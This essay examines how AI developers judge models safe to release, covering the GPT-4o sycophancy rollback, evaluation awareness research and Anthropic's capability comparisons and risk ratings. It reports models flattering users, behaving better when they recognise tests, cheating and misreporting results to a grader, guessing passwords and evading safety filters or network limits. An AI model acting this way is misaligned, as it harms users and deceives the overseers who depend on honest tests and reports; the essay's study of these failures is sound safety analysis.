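In this hypothetical example, a company reviews 100 updates to its models, 5 of which would do harm after release. Its check flags 60% of the harmful updates and mistakenly flags 10% of the harmless ones. After the models gain new abilities, 20 of every 100 updates are harmful. Staff run the check exactly as before, and it still flags 10% of the harmless updates, but it catches only 30% of the harmful ones because the new faults look less like the old ones. The figures below are averages, so two of them include half an update.

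| Per 100 updates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates | 5 | 20 |
| Harmful updates that the check flags | 3 | 6 |
| Harmful updates that pass | 2 | 14 |
| Harmless updates that pass | 85.5 | 72 |
| All updates that pass | 87.5 | 86 |
| Share of passed updates that are harmful | 2.3% | 16.3% |

An update that passes is now about seven times as likely to be harmful. Either change alone would have had a smaller effect. With 20 harmful updates and detection still at 60%, 10% of passing updates would be harmful. With 5 harmful updates and detection down to 30%, about 3.9% would be.

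The company would have trouble noticing any of this from the check itself. The check used to flag 12.5 updates in 100 and now flags 14, a difference that could easily be chance. About 43% of its flags are now correct, up from 24%, so a manager who judges the check by its false alarms would conclude that it had improved. The company can detect the rise in false reassurance only by finding out what happened with the updates that passed, so the problem stays hidden for as long as feedback is slow.

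Even before the change, a reviewer would have learned little from experience. In 100 updates, a reviewer sees three harmful ones that the check has flagged and hears about two more only if the damage comes to light. Kahneman and Klein discuss a similar problem with bank loans. They class predicting defaults as a low-validity task because so few borrowers default, and they recommend leaving it to an algorithm. But they say that using an algorithm also requires certain conditions, including a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. Banks have records of many loans and know which ones went unpaid, but a company with a new kind of AI model has no comparable records.

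### Why novelty can favour a simple rule

When a rule of thumb no longer meets the four conditions, replacing it with a fuller analysis may lead to larger errors, because a complex model also has to learn from the past and there may be few relevant cases. This is the best argument for using rules of thumb in a new situation, and some evidence supports it.

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study that compared 14 sophisticated methods for dividing money among assets with the rule of putting an equal share into each. Across seven investment problems, the sophisticated methods estimated their parameters from ten years of stock data, while the equal-shares rule used no data. The equal-shares rule ranked first of the 15 on one measure of returns and fifth on another that adjusts for risk, and none of the other methods consistently earned more. Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for work on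 how to divide money optimally, used equal shares for his own retirement savings.

Flu is one case in which the world changed suddenly. Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were due to flu. According to Gigerenzer, Google built it by analyzing some 50 million search terms, and the first version used 45 variables. In the summer of 2009, swine flu broke out unexpectedly and the system underestimated its spread. Google's engineers responded by raising the number of variables to 160.

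In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google's system with the simple rule that this week's share of flu visits will equal the most recent known share. Gigerenzer reports the results for weekly data from March 2007 to August 2015 in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an article for Behavioral Scientist. Flu accounted for an average of 1.8% of visits. Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.38 percentage points and the simple rule's by 0.20, and excluding the swine flu period made little difference. Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue that in quickly changing situations, simple rules can adapt quickly and guard against fitting chance patterns in past data.

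The argument carries over to AI fairly well. Suppose a company wants to estimate the probability that its next model will cause a catastrophe. It can learn from only a few earlier models, probably none of which caused one, and it has no settled list of the factors that matter. A detailed risk model would need many guessed inputs, and errors in those guesses would carry through to an answer that looked precise. The company could apply a rule such as "no new agent gets access to live systems in its first month" without making those guesses.

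The flu rule, however, had an advantage that deployment rules usually lack. It received the true outcome every week, which is exactly the feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for. "The last model was fine, so this one will be" has the same form, but nobody supplies a weekly count of the harm that AI models have done. The flu rule also failed to predict swine flu. It was wrong when the numbers jumped and then caught up, which matters little when success is measured by average error over eight years. When a harm is severe, a single wrong prediction could do all the damage. *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer*, a report on his research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, calls the flu case an "existence proof", which seems right because one success can't establish how often simple rules win.

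The equal-shares rule may be the better example for AI companies to follow, because it limits what an investor can lose through a wrong prediction and makes no prediction itself. The one-month rule similarly limits the damage a misjudged agent can do. Such rules can still fail if the limit is too loose, but they depend less on anyone having learned to recognise a dangerous model.

Kahneman and Klein also agreed on a method that needs no record of past cases, which Klein calls a premortem. A team describes its plan, then imagines that it has been carried out and ended in disaster. Each member takes two minutes to write down why, and the leader reads out the first reason. This is meant to draw out doubts that people tend to suppress once an organisation has committed to a plan. Before a release, it might prompt a tester to voice a worry that no test score supports, though it can't reveal a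 danger that nobody in the room can imagine.

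## Can hands-on impressions catch what tests miss?

Hands-on impressions caught something the tests missed in April 2025, when some of OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its evaluations. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days. This is probably the best published case for listening to experienced testers, and OpenAI described it in enough detail to show what the testers noticed and what they missed.

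### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the company uses and how much weight it gives each one.

In the April update, OpenAI combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them whatever they say. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding their approval probably added to the problem.

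The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

The hands-on testers were less happy. Some reported that GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during these tests, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

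OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well and satisfied users because of a few subjective impressions from testers. It launched the update, citing the users' positive response. It later called this "the wrong call" and said the testers had been noticing something its metrics missed.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model on similar ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' judgement was at least partly independent of the new reward signal because they compared the model with the company's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy.

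The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported, including one praising a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Another user said that after an hour of conversation, the model began insisting the user was a divine messenger.

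OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behaviour before each launch and to block a launch on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. It also added sycophancy evaluations and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early and give feedback. Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

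### How much one success proves

The testers' informal judgement was a better guide than the metrics in this case, but the company followed the metrics. This doesn't show that companies should usually side with testers when the two disagree.

The testers sensed a fault but did not identify it. Their unease about tone could have meant that the model was a little too chatty, so it gave OpenAI nothing specific to fix, but it was a reason to investigate. Two days of monitoring real use exposed the problem, so a few days spent reading long, personal conversations with the new model might have exposed it before launch. A short delay to investigate would have been a sensible third option, besides the two OpenAI presents, launching the model or withholding it.

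We also know about this warning only because it turned out to be right. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of updates that made testers uneasy and then caused no trouble, and that number affects how much weight their unease deserves. Suppose that 1 update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. They will then be uneasy about 32.5% of all updates, and about 12% of those will be faulty. That is more than double the 5% rate among all updates, but about seven in eight of their warnings would still be false alarms. If they felt uneasy about 60% of the sound updates instead, under 7% of the updates that worried them would be faulty.

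Even a 12% chance could justify delaying an update by a week when 500 million people use the product each week, the figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But it would be a poor reason to abandon the update. A company could work out its own error rates by having testers record a verdict before each release and comparing those verdicts with what happened later. This would take very little effort, but the interview studies of product teams suggest that few people keep such records.

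The testers' success also concerned the tone of ordinary answers. If expertise is fractionated, as Kahneman and Klein suggest, that success is little evidence that they would catch other kinds of fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides somewhat broader support for hands-on experience. It reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. Those failures came up during real work, though, which is a more demanding trial than a few hours of trying a model out.

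### Why a tester rarely sees a rare fault

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others, the chance that a sample of *n* conversations contains no example of it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a tester who samples 200 has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of missing it completely, however skilled they are at recognising it. The table gives this chance for other frequencies and sample sizes.

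| How often the behaviour occurs | 200 conversations | 3,000 conversations | 30,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 74% | 5% |

Users soon find what the tester missed. If 500 million people each had just one conversation a week, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would occur about 500,000 times a week.

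The calculation treats the tester's conversations as a random sample of real use, which isn't quite fair to good testers. Their main advantage over a random sample is that they follow up odd answers and steer towards subjects on which earlier models went wrong. If this makes a fault that users meet once in 1,000 conversations ten times as common in testing, the chance of missing it in 200 conversations falls from 82% to 13%.

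Testers can also unknowingly steer away from problems. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than a year earlier. A tester who mostly asks short, practical questions could therefore see less sycophancy than users do. In its first statement, the company also said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. If a fault takes an hour to appear, a tester may not see it even in two hundred short chats.

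Software can sample far more conversations than a person can. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them before its release. This helps catch rare faults and makes the sample more like real use. But an automated reader that wasn't instructed to look for sycophancy could have processed a million replies from the April model and reported nothing unusual.

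### When the model recognises the test

Both kinds of check rely on a model behaving roughly the same in a test as it does elsewhere. That is less safe to assume if the model can recognise that someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness.

A tester can be much more likely to miss a fault when the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 100 ordinary conversations. A tester who samples 200 has a 13% chance of missing it. If the model recognises nine in ten of those conversations as tests and avoids the fault in them, only the other 20 can reveal it, and the chance of missing it rises to 82%. A larger sample would help a little, but no sample would be large enough if the model recognised every conversation as a test.

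In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an early measurement of models' awareness that they are being tested. Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this awareness rose from about 2% to 20.6%, with the higher figure coming from experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. He also reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when the awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. This is worrying because it means the test makes the model look safer than it is.

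Percentages of this kind depend heavily on the test. Hobbhahn recalled that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had remarked on being tested in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, but Apollo found it reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs in some tests of scheming. These percentages also include only the cases where a model writes about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, simple statistical classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity. A model's internal activity can therefore differ between test prompts and real ones even when the model doesn't mention the difference.

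Another approach is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts, half of each kind. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* gives the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The best models scored only 0.71 to 0.77 on plain chat, which suggests that a tester chatting freely may be harder to recognise than an artificial task for an agent. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

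*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and a new set of 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. A score of 0.89 means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, the model rates the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The scores measure how well models can recognize tests when asked directly, so they are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how often models think about tests unprompted.

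Figures for newer models are meant to show how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's findings.

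### Formal tests have the same weakness

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in a formal evaluation and in similar situations in real use. The tasks were long ones in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluation, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation runs, the models stated in their reasoning that they were in a test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

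Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for. The evaluation measured whether agents respected warnings. Models that guessed this succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it. Telling a model that it was being evaluated didn't significantly change its performance, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed it a lot. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models are a small sample.

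So a formal evaluation can produce false reassurance or a false alarm, depending on the model's guess. The problem also tends to return after developers fix it. Infobae's report on OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even replayed conversations can give the test away if the simulated replies from the model's tools are inconsistent.

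Companies disagree somewhat about how much evaluation awareness matters. Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.8 that the hints of it were concerning but seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. The company was more cautious in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, and acknowledged that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was reasonable, since a good result would have been weak evidence of alignment.

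Formal tests have an advantage over hands-on checks in that researchers can run the same task many times and change a single detail. In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The added line tells the model that it is being tested and also hints at the test's purpose, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. It comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

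The same post contains a small counterpart to the GPT-4o case. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that peralice thought the model might really have become honest. The automated grader still marked some runs as cheating, but after skimming them and reading the model's account of its work, peralice suspected the grader had bugs. A closer look at the code showed the grader was right. The model had misreported the numbers its solutions used, and its explanations were convincing enough to mislead an experienced reader.

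## Is a model safe because it resembles one already released?

Thorough testing is slow, and a model that recognises a test may mislead the testers anyway. Developers therefore often compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The earlier model proved acceptable.
2. The new model is no more capable than the earlier one.
3. So the new model is acceptable too.

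The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because capability is only one of the things that determine risk. A model might do harm by several routes, such as helping someone make a weapon or sabotaging its developer's research. A simple way to write its total risk is:

Risk = Σ (exposure × chance of harmful behaviour × chance of success × severity), summed over all routes

- Exposure is the number of occasions on which the model could do harm by that route. It rises with more users or wider permissions.
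- The chance of harmful behaviour is the chance that the model starts doing something harmful on such an occasion, whether on its own initiative or because a user asked.
- The chance of success is the chance that the behaviour gets past the safeguards and leads to real harm.
- Severity is the amount of harm that follows.

Greater capability mainly raises the chance of success and the severity. If none of the four factors has risen on any route, the total risk can't have risen either, and the argument is sound. If one has risen, a fall in another may make up for it, but someone has to estimate the size of both changes, which the comparison was meant to avoid. Suppose a new model is half as likely as the old one to succeed at some harmful task, but people use it for that task 100 times as often. If the other factors stay the same, the risk on that route is 50 times as high, even though the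 new model is weaker.

Anthropic divides risk similarly in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on that document, thezvi writes that the company multiplies the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nothing prevents. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model works towards something its developer would object to. thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Comparing models is appealing largely because it requires knowing only whether each term has risen or fallen.

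### How Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with stronger models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. It compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had not made generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the company's "capability frontier" and that catastrophic risk remained low with the safeguards in place.

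Anthropic also used the comparison to decide which tests to run. It had already concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. Because Opus 4.8 seemed weaker, Anthropic ran only automated tests of these abilities. It skipped red teaming by experts and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help.

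To assess the chemical weapons risk of Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied on expert tests of Mythos Preview. The experts had found that Mythos Preview saved time with the scientific literature but sometimes made errors that would lead to failure. Opus 4.8 did no better overall than Mythos Preview on automated biology tests or on a test of organic chemistry, so Anthropic considered its chemical risk "bounded by these prior findings". The inference is reasonable but indirect, since most of the tests behind it were about biology.

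Opus 4.8 did score higher on two of the automated biology tests. One measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. According to the grading script, Opus 4.8 succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believed the gap arose mainly because the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. That may well be right, but if Mythos Preview's score is wrong, the test can't show that Opus 4.8 is no better.

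In July, Anthropic used the same argument for Claude Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes it as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, then the company's strongest generally available model. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's misalignment risk as very low and found no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same rating. Fable 5 is a version of Claude Mythos 5 with additional safeguards, and Anthropic used Mythos 5 as the reference for dangerous abilities.

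This time, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, the reference model, on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on some of them. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 at helping to develop new weapons, and supported this with a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only attempt. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two attempts and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

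Three runs are weak evidence for overriding a set of automated tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't run these experiments at scale. The runs do show how a model manages a long project, which short tests could miss. But checking too much is a habit that a user might be able to correct with better instructions or different tools, whereas a lack of knowledge would be harder to fix.

This reasoning is also somewhat circular. Anthropic left out expert red teaming and uplift trials because Opus 5 had not exceeded Mythos 5, but those were among the tests most likely to show whether it had.

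### What the comparison left to other tests

Anthropic based its case for each model on more than the comparison. It ran automated audits of both models' behaviour, reviewed their training data, monitored their use by its own staff, and tested their ability to act covertly. The UK AI Security Institute also tested both models. In the biology tests of Opus 5, Anthropic included a version without safeguards and reported the highest score from several stages of training, to reduce the risk of underestimating the model.

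Many of these tests concern how likely a model is to behave harmfully, which a comparison of capabilities leaves out. During internal use, Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, about the same rate as Mythos 5. In one case, an intermediate version lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not consider occasional actions of this kind a significant risk, because the model was trying to finish a user's task.

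Anthropic also recognised that wider release raises exposure. Opus 4.8 did not have the restricted access that Mythos Preview had, so the company considered two more ways a model could cause harm, by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. It also considered new routes to harm when it released Fable 5 to the public.

Some of the other factors did rise. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic reported that its safeguards eliminated the difference in practice. The company gave Opus 5 the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. That should help programmers secure their own software, but it also makes one kind of misuse easier than with Fable 5. A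 manager who knew only that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" would have missed this difference in safeguards.

### How an overall score hides an uneven profile

Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Opus 5, supposedly the weaker model, scored 162.1, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Anthropic called the two statistically indistinguishable, but the 95% interval for Opus 5 ran from 158.0 to 167.3. thezvi estimates that 1.5 points on this index is about a month of progress, so the interval covers about six months. The two models could therefore still differ meaningfully in capability.

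The average also hides large differences on particular tasks:

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI training code (hard version) | 14.19 times | 8.36 times |
| Virology questions that include images | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Complex tests passed in a compiler-writing task | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| Complete exploits of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 99 | 132 |
| Protein designs delivered, out of 30 | 17 and 0 (two runs) | 30 (one run) |

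A model could therefore get the same overall score by being better at research engineering or by being better at breaking into software. Because harm comes through specific capabilities, a model can be average overall and still surpass every earlier model in the capability that matters. Anthropic examined the main risk areas separately, but a customer or manager who sees only the overall score is more likely to miss such a change.

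An internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2 is an even clearer example. thezvi reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of finding the root causes of real problems from Anthropic's own work. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and gave it fewer general skills, which would hold down its overall score.

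The choice of reference model matters as much as the choice of score. Anthropic presented Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, which produced only 2 complete exploits in the test where Opus 5 produced 99. Opus 5 was much better at cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, though weaker than Mythos 5. Someone replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 in an existing product would care more about how those two models compare.

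Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does not advance the frontier and that its misalignment risk is very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". A customer who approves Sonnet 5 because the last Sonnet was fine overlooks this increase in risk.

### What became of the reference model

The first premise, that the earlier model proved acceptable, deserves as much scrutiny as the comparison. In these cases, "acceptable" meant that Anthropic had rated the earlier model's risk as low enough, and that rating changed within months.

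| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | No higher than for Mythos Preview |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Very low, partly by comparison with Fable 5 |
| 14 August | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The sequence began with Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview. The August entry comes from Anthropic's second comprehensive risk report, which covered the situation up to 15 July and so left out Opus 5, released nine days later. The report did cover Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. Anthropic had used Fable 5's "very low" risk rating to support the release of Opus 5, but three weeks later it rated the risk from the underlying model as "low". The comparison with Fable 5 therefore no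 longer seems to support a "very low" rating for Opus 5.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents, in which AI agents had reached real systems from what were meant to be contained tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain, so the change shows that it had been more confident in June than it later thought justified, not that Mythos 5 had become more dangerous since then. The assessment of Opus 5 relied on that earlier confidence.

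thezvi agrees that the uncertainty justified at least "low" and would lean towards "medium". One of the objections follows from treating risk as a sum. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. So the total could not have been "very low" even if every other part was.

Verbal ratings like these are easy to confuse, and thezvi notes that they seem to have no strict definitions. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, which had listed the misalignment risk as "low" although the card's analysis put it at "very low". By August, the official rating was "low".

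A reference assessment can also be wrong from the start. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by thezvi on a cybersecurity blog, reports that Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (the automated filters that block dangerous requests). In May, Anthropic had called this risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.8 and referred readers to its most recent risk report for the reasons. An error in the February assessment could therefore carry over to a model released three months later. Comparing the models' abilities would not have revealed the error, because the problem was a missing safeguard.

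Another part of the February report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable" Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's outside review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, had already concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim may still have been true, but anyone who applied it to a weaker model would have been relying on the same inadequate support.

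### How small steps add up

Another weakness of comparing successive models is that each model can become the reference for the next. Suppose a company treats any gain of up to 10% as too small to need fresh testing. After ten gains of 10%, ability has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, though no single step was large enough to require new tests. If exposure also grows by 10% at each step, the product of the two grows by a factor of about 6.7.

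Anthropic made no such allowance in its argument for Opus 5, because it claimed that the model was no more capable. But measurement error has much the same effect. With an interval more than nine points wide, a gain of 1.5 points will usually look like no gain. Six such gains would add up to nine points, and a company that compared each model only with the one before it might never see a clear difference.

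The remedy is to measure from a fixed point. In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, required a new comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed in full, or when six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The starting point stayed the same until the next full assessment, so small steps added up. If each step increased effective compute by 10%, the fifteenth would pass the fourfold limit, though the six-month limit would probably apply sooner.

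These triggers were crude, because computing power is only a rough guide to ability and a model can gain a dangerous skill well before a fourfold increase. The advantage of the triggers was that people under pressure to release a model did not have to decide whether a change was big enough to matter.

The policy in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.8 relies more on judgement. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks", so each newly analysed model raises the threshold for the next. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports on all its models, which give some protection against drift. The first two appeared in February and August 2026. It also assesses its frontier models in their own right, so its comparisons don't form an unbroken chain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable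 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a model that advances the frontier.

thezvi would prefer firmer commitments and argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count. That seems right for a trigger whose only consequence is more testing. A false alarm then costs some time and money, and a company that finds its number too sensitive can change it after the release, when less depends on the answer.

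### When a comparison is enough

The best argument for the resemblance rule is that expert testing is scarce. Between 28 May and 1 September 2026, Anthropic published system cards for five releases, two of which each covered a pair of models. Red teaming and uplift trials need skilled people, and repeating them for a model clearly weaker than one already tested would leave less time for the models in which testers are most likely to find something new.

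Developers also have to rely on resemblance to some extent. Anthropic ran its AI research tests for Opus 5 on an earlier version that it considered representative of the final one. thezvi reports that when Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it internally, most or all of the evidence came from earlier versions. A company that refused to rely on results from earlier versions would have to restart its tests after every change in training.

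Comparisons can lead to more caution, too. When tests showed Opus 5 approaching Mythos 5 in some cybersecurity skills, Anthropic gave Opus 5 safeguards close to those of Fable 5. If the company had treated Opus 5 only as the next Opus model, it might have kept the safeguards it used for Opus 4.8.

The rule is sound for a model that is weaker than the released one in every relevant respect, as long as its tendencies are no worse, its safeguards are at least as strong, and it has no more users or permissions. An older, smaller model offered to the same customers under the same restrictions might qualify. A new model that is cheaper to run often won't, because lower prices lead to more use.

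Companies can write these conditions down in advance. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) specified the conditions under which the report would also cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, even though Haiku is the company's line of small models.

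## Is a model safe because it cannot yet do the dangerous thing?

Anthropic cleared Opus 4.8 partly by comparing it with Mythos Preview, and that comparison depended on an earlier finding that Mythos Preview could not do certain dangerous things. Findings of this kind support many release decisions. The argument from inability goes like this:

1. To cause a particular harm, a model needs a certain ability.
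2. Any model with that ability would pass a certain test.
3. This model fails the test, even at its best.
4. So it lacks the ability, and safeguards against that harm can wait.

Unlike the argument from resemblance, this one is valid, so the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. It also makes a model's tendencies matter much less, because a model that can't design a weapon won't design one, whatever its tendencies. The second and third steps are difficult because the second needs a test that is hard in the right way and the third needs full elicitation.

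### What kind of test can rule a danger out

A model's failure on a test is informative only if the test is easier than causing the harm. Anthropic built one of its internal test suites on this principle, using small research tasks, some scaled down from the company's own projects. A model that couldn't do most of them would fall short of what the company expects from an entry-level researcher, so a low score is strong evidence that the model can't replace one. A high score doesn't show that the model can do the whole job, which also includes vaguer work that lasts for weeks.

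But a model normally exceeds the limit on such a test some time before it becomes dangerous, and after that the test can no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic set the limit for this suite at 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 0.612.

Suppose 1 model in 10 has some dangerous ability. On a demanding test, 90% of the harmless models fail. Among the dangerous models, 2% fail if the testers elicit their full ability, and 40% fail if the elicitation is poor. Later the models improve and the test saturates, so that 90% of harmless models and 98% of dangerous ones pass.

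| Test | Result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | – | 10% |
| Demanding test, full elicitation | Fails | 0.2% |
| Demanding test, poor elicitation | Fails | 4.7% |
| Saturated test | Passes | 10.8% |

Poor elicitation makes a failing result about 19 times less reassuring, even though the score is the same. Passing the saturated test barely changes the estimate.

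### How much elicitation can change a result

Anthropic made some effort to draw out Opus 4.6's capabilities. It tested versions of the model without the usual safety training, revised its prompts after studying failures, ran each research task 30 times and mostly reported the best run. Even so, one result more than doubled when the company changed the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

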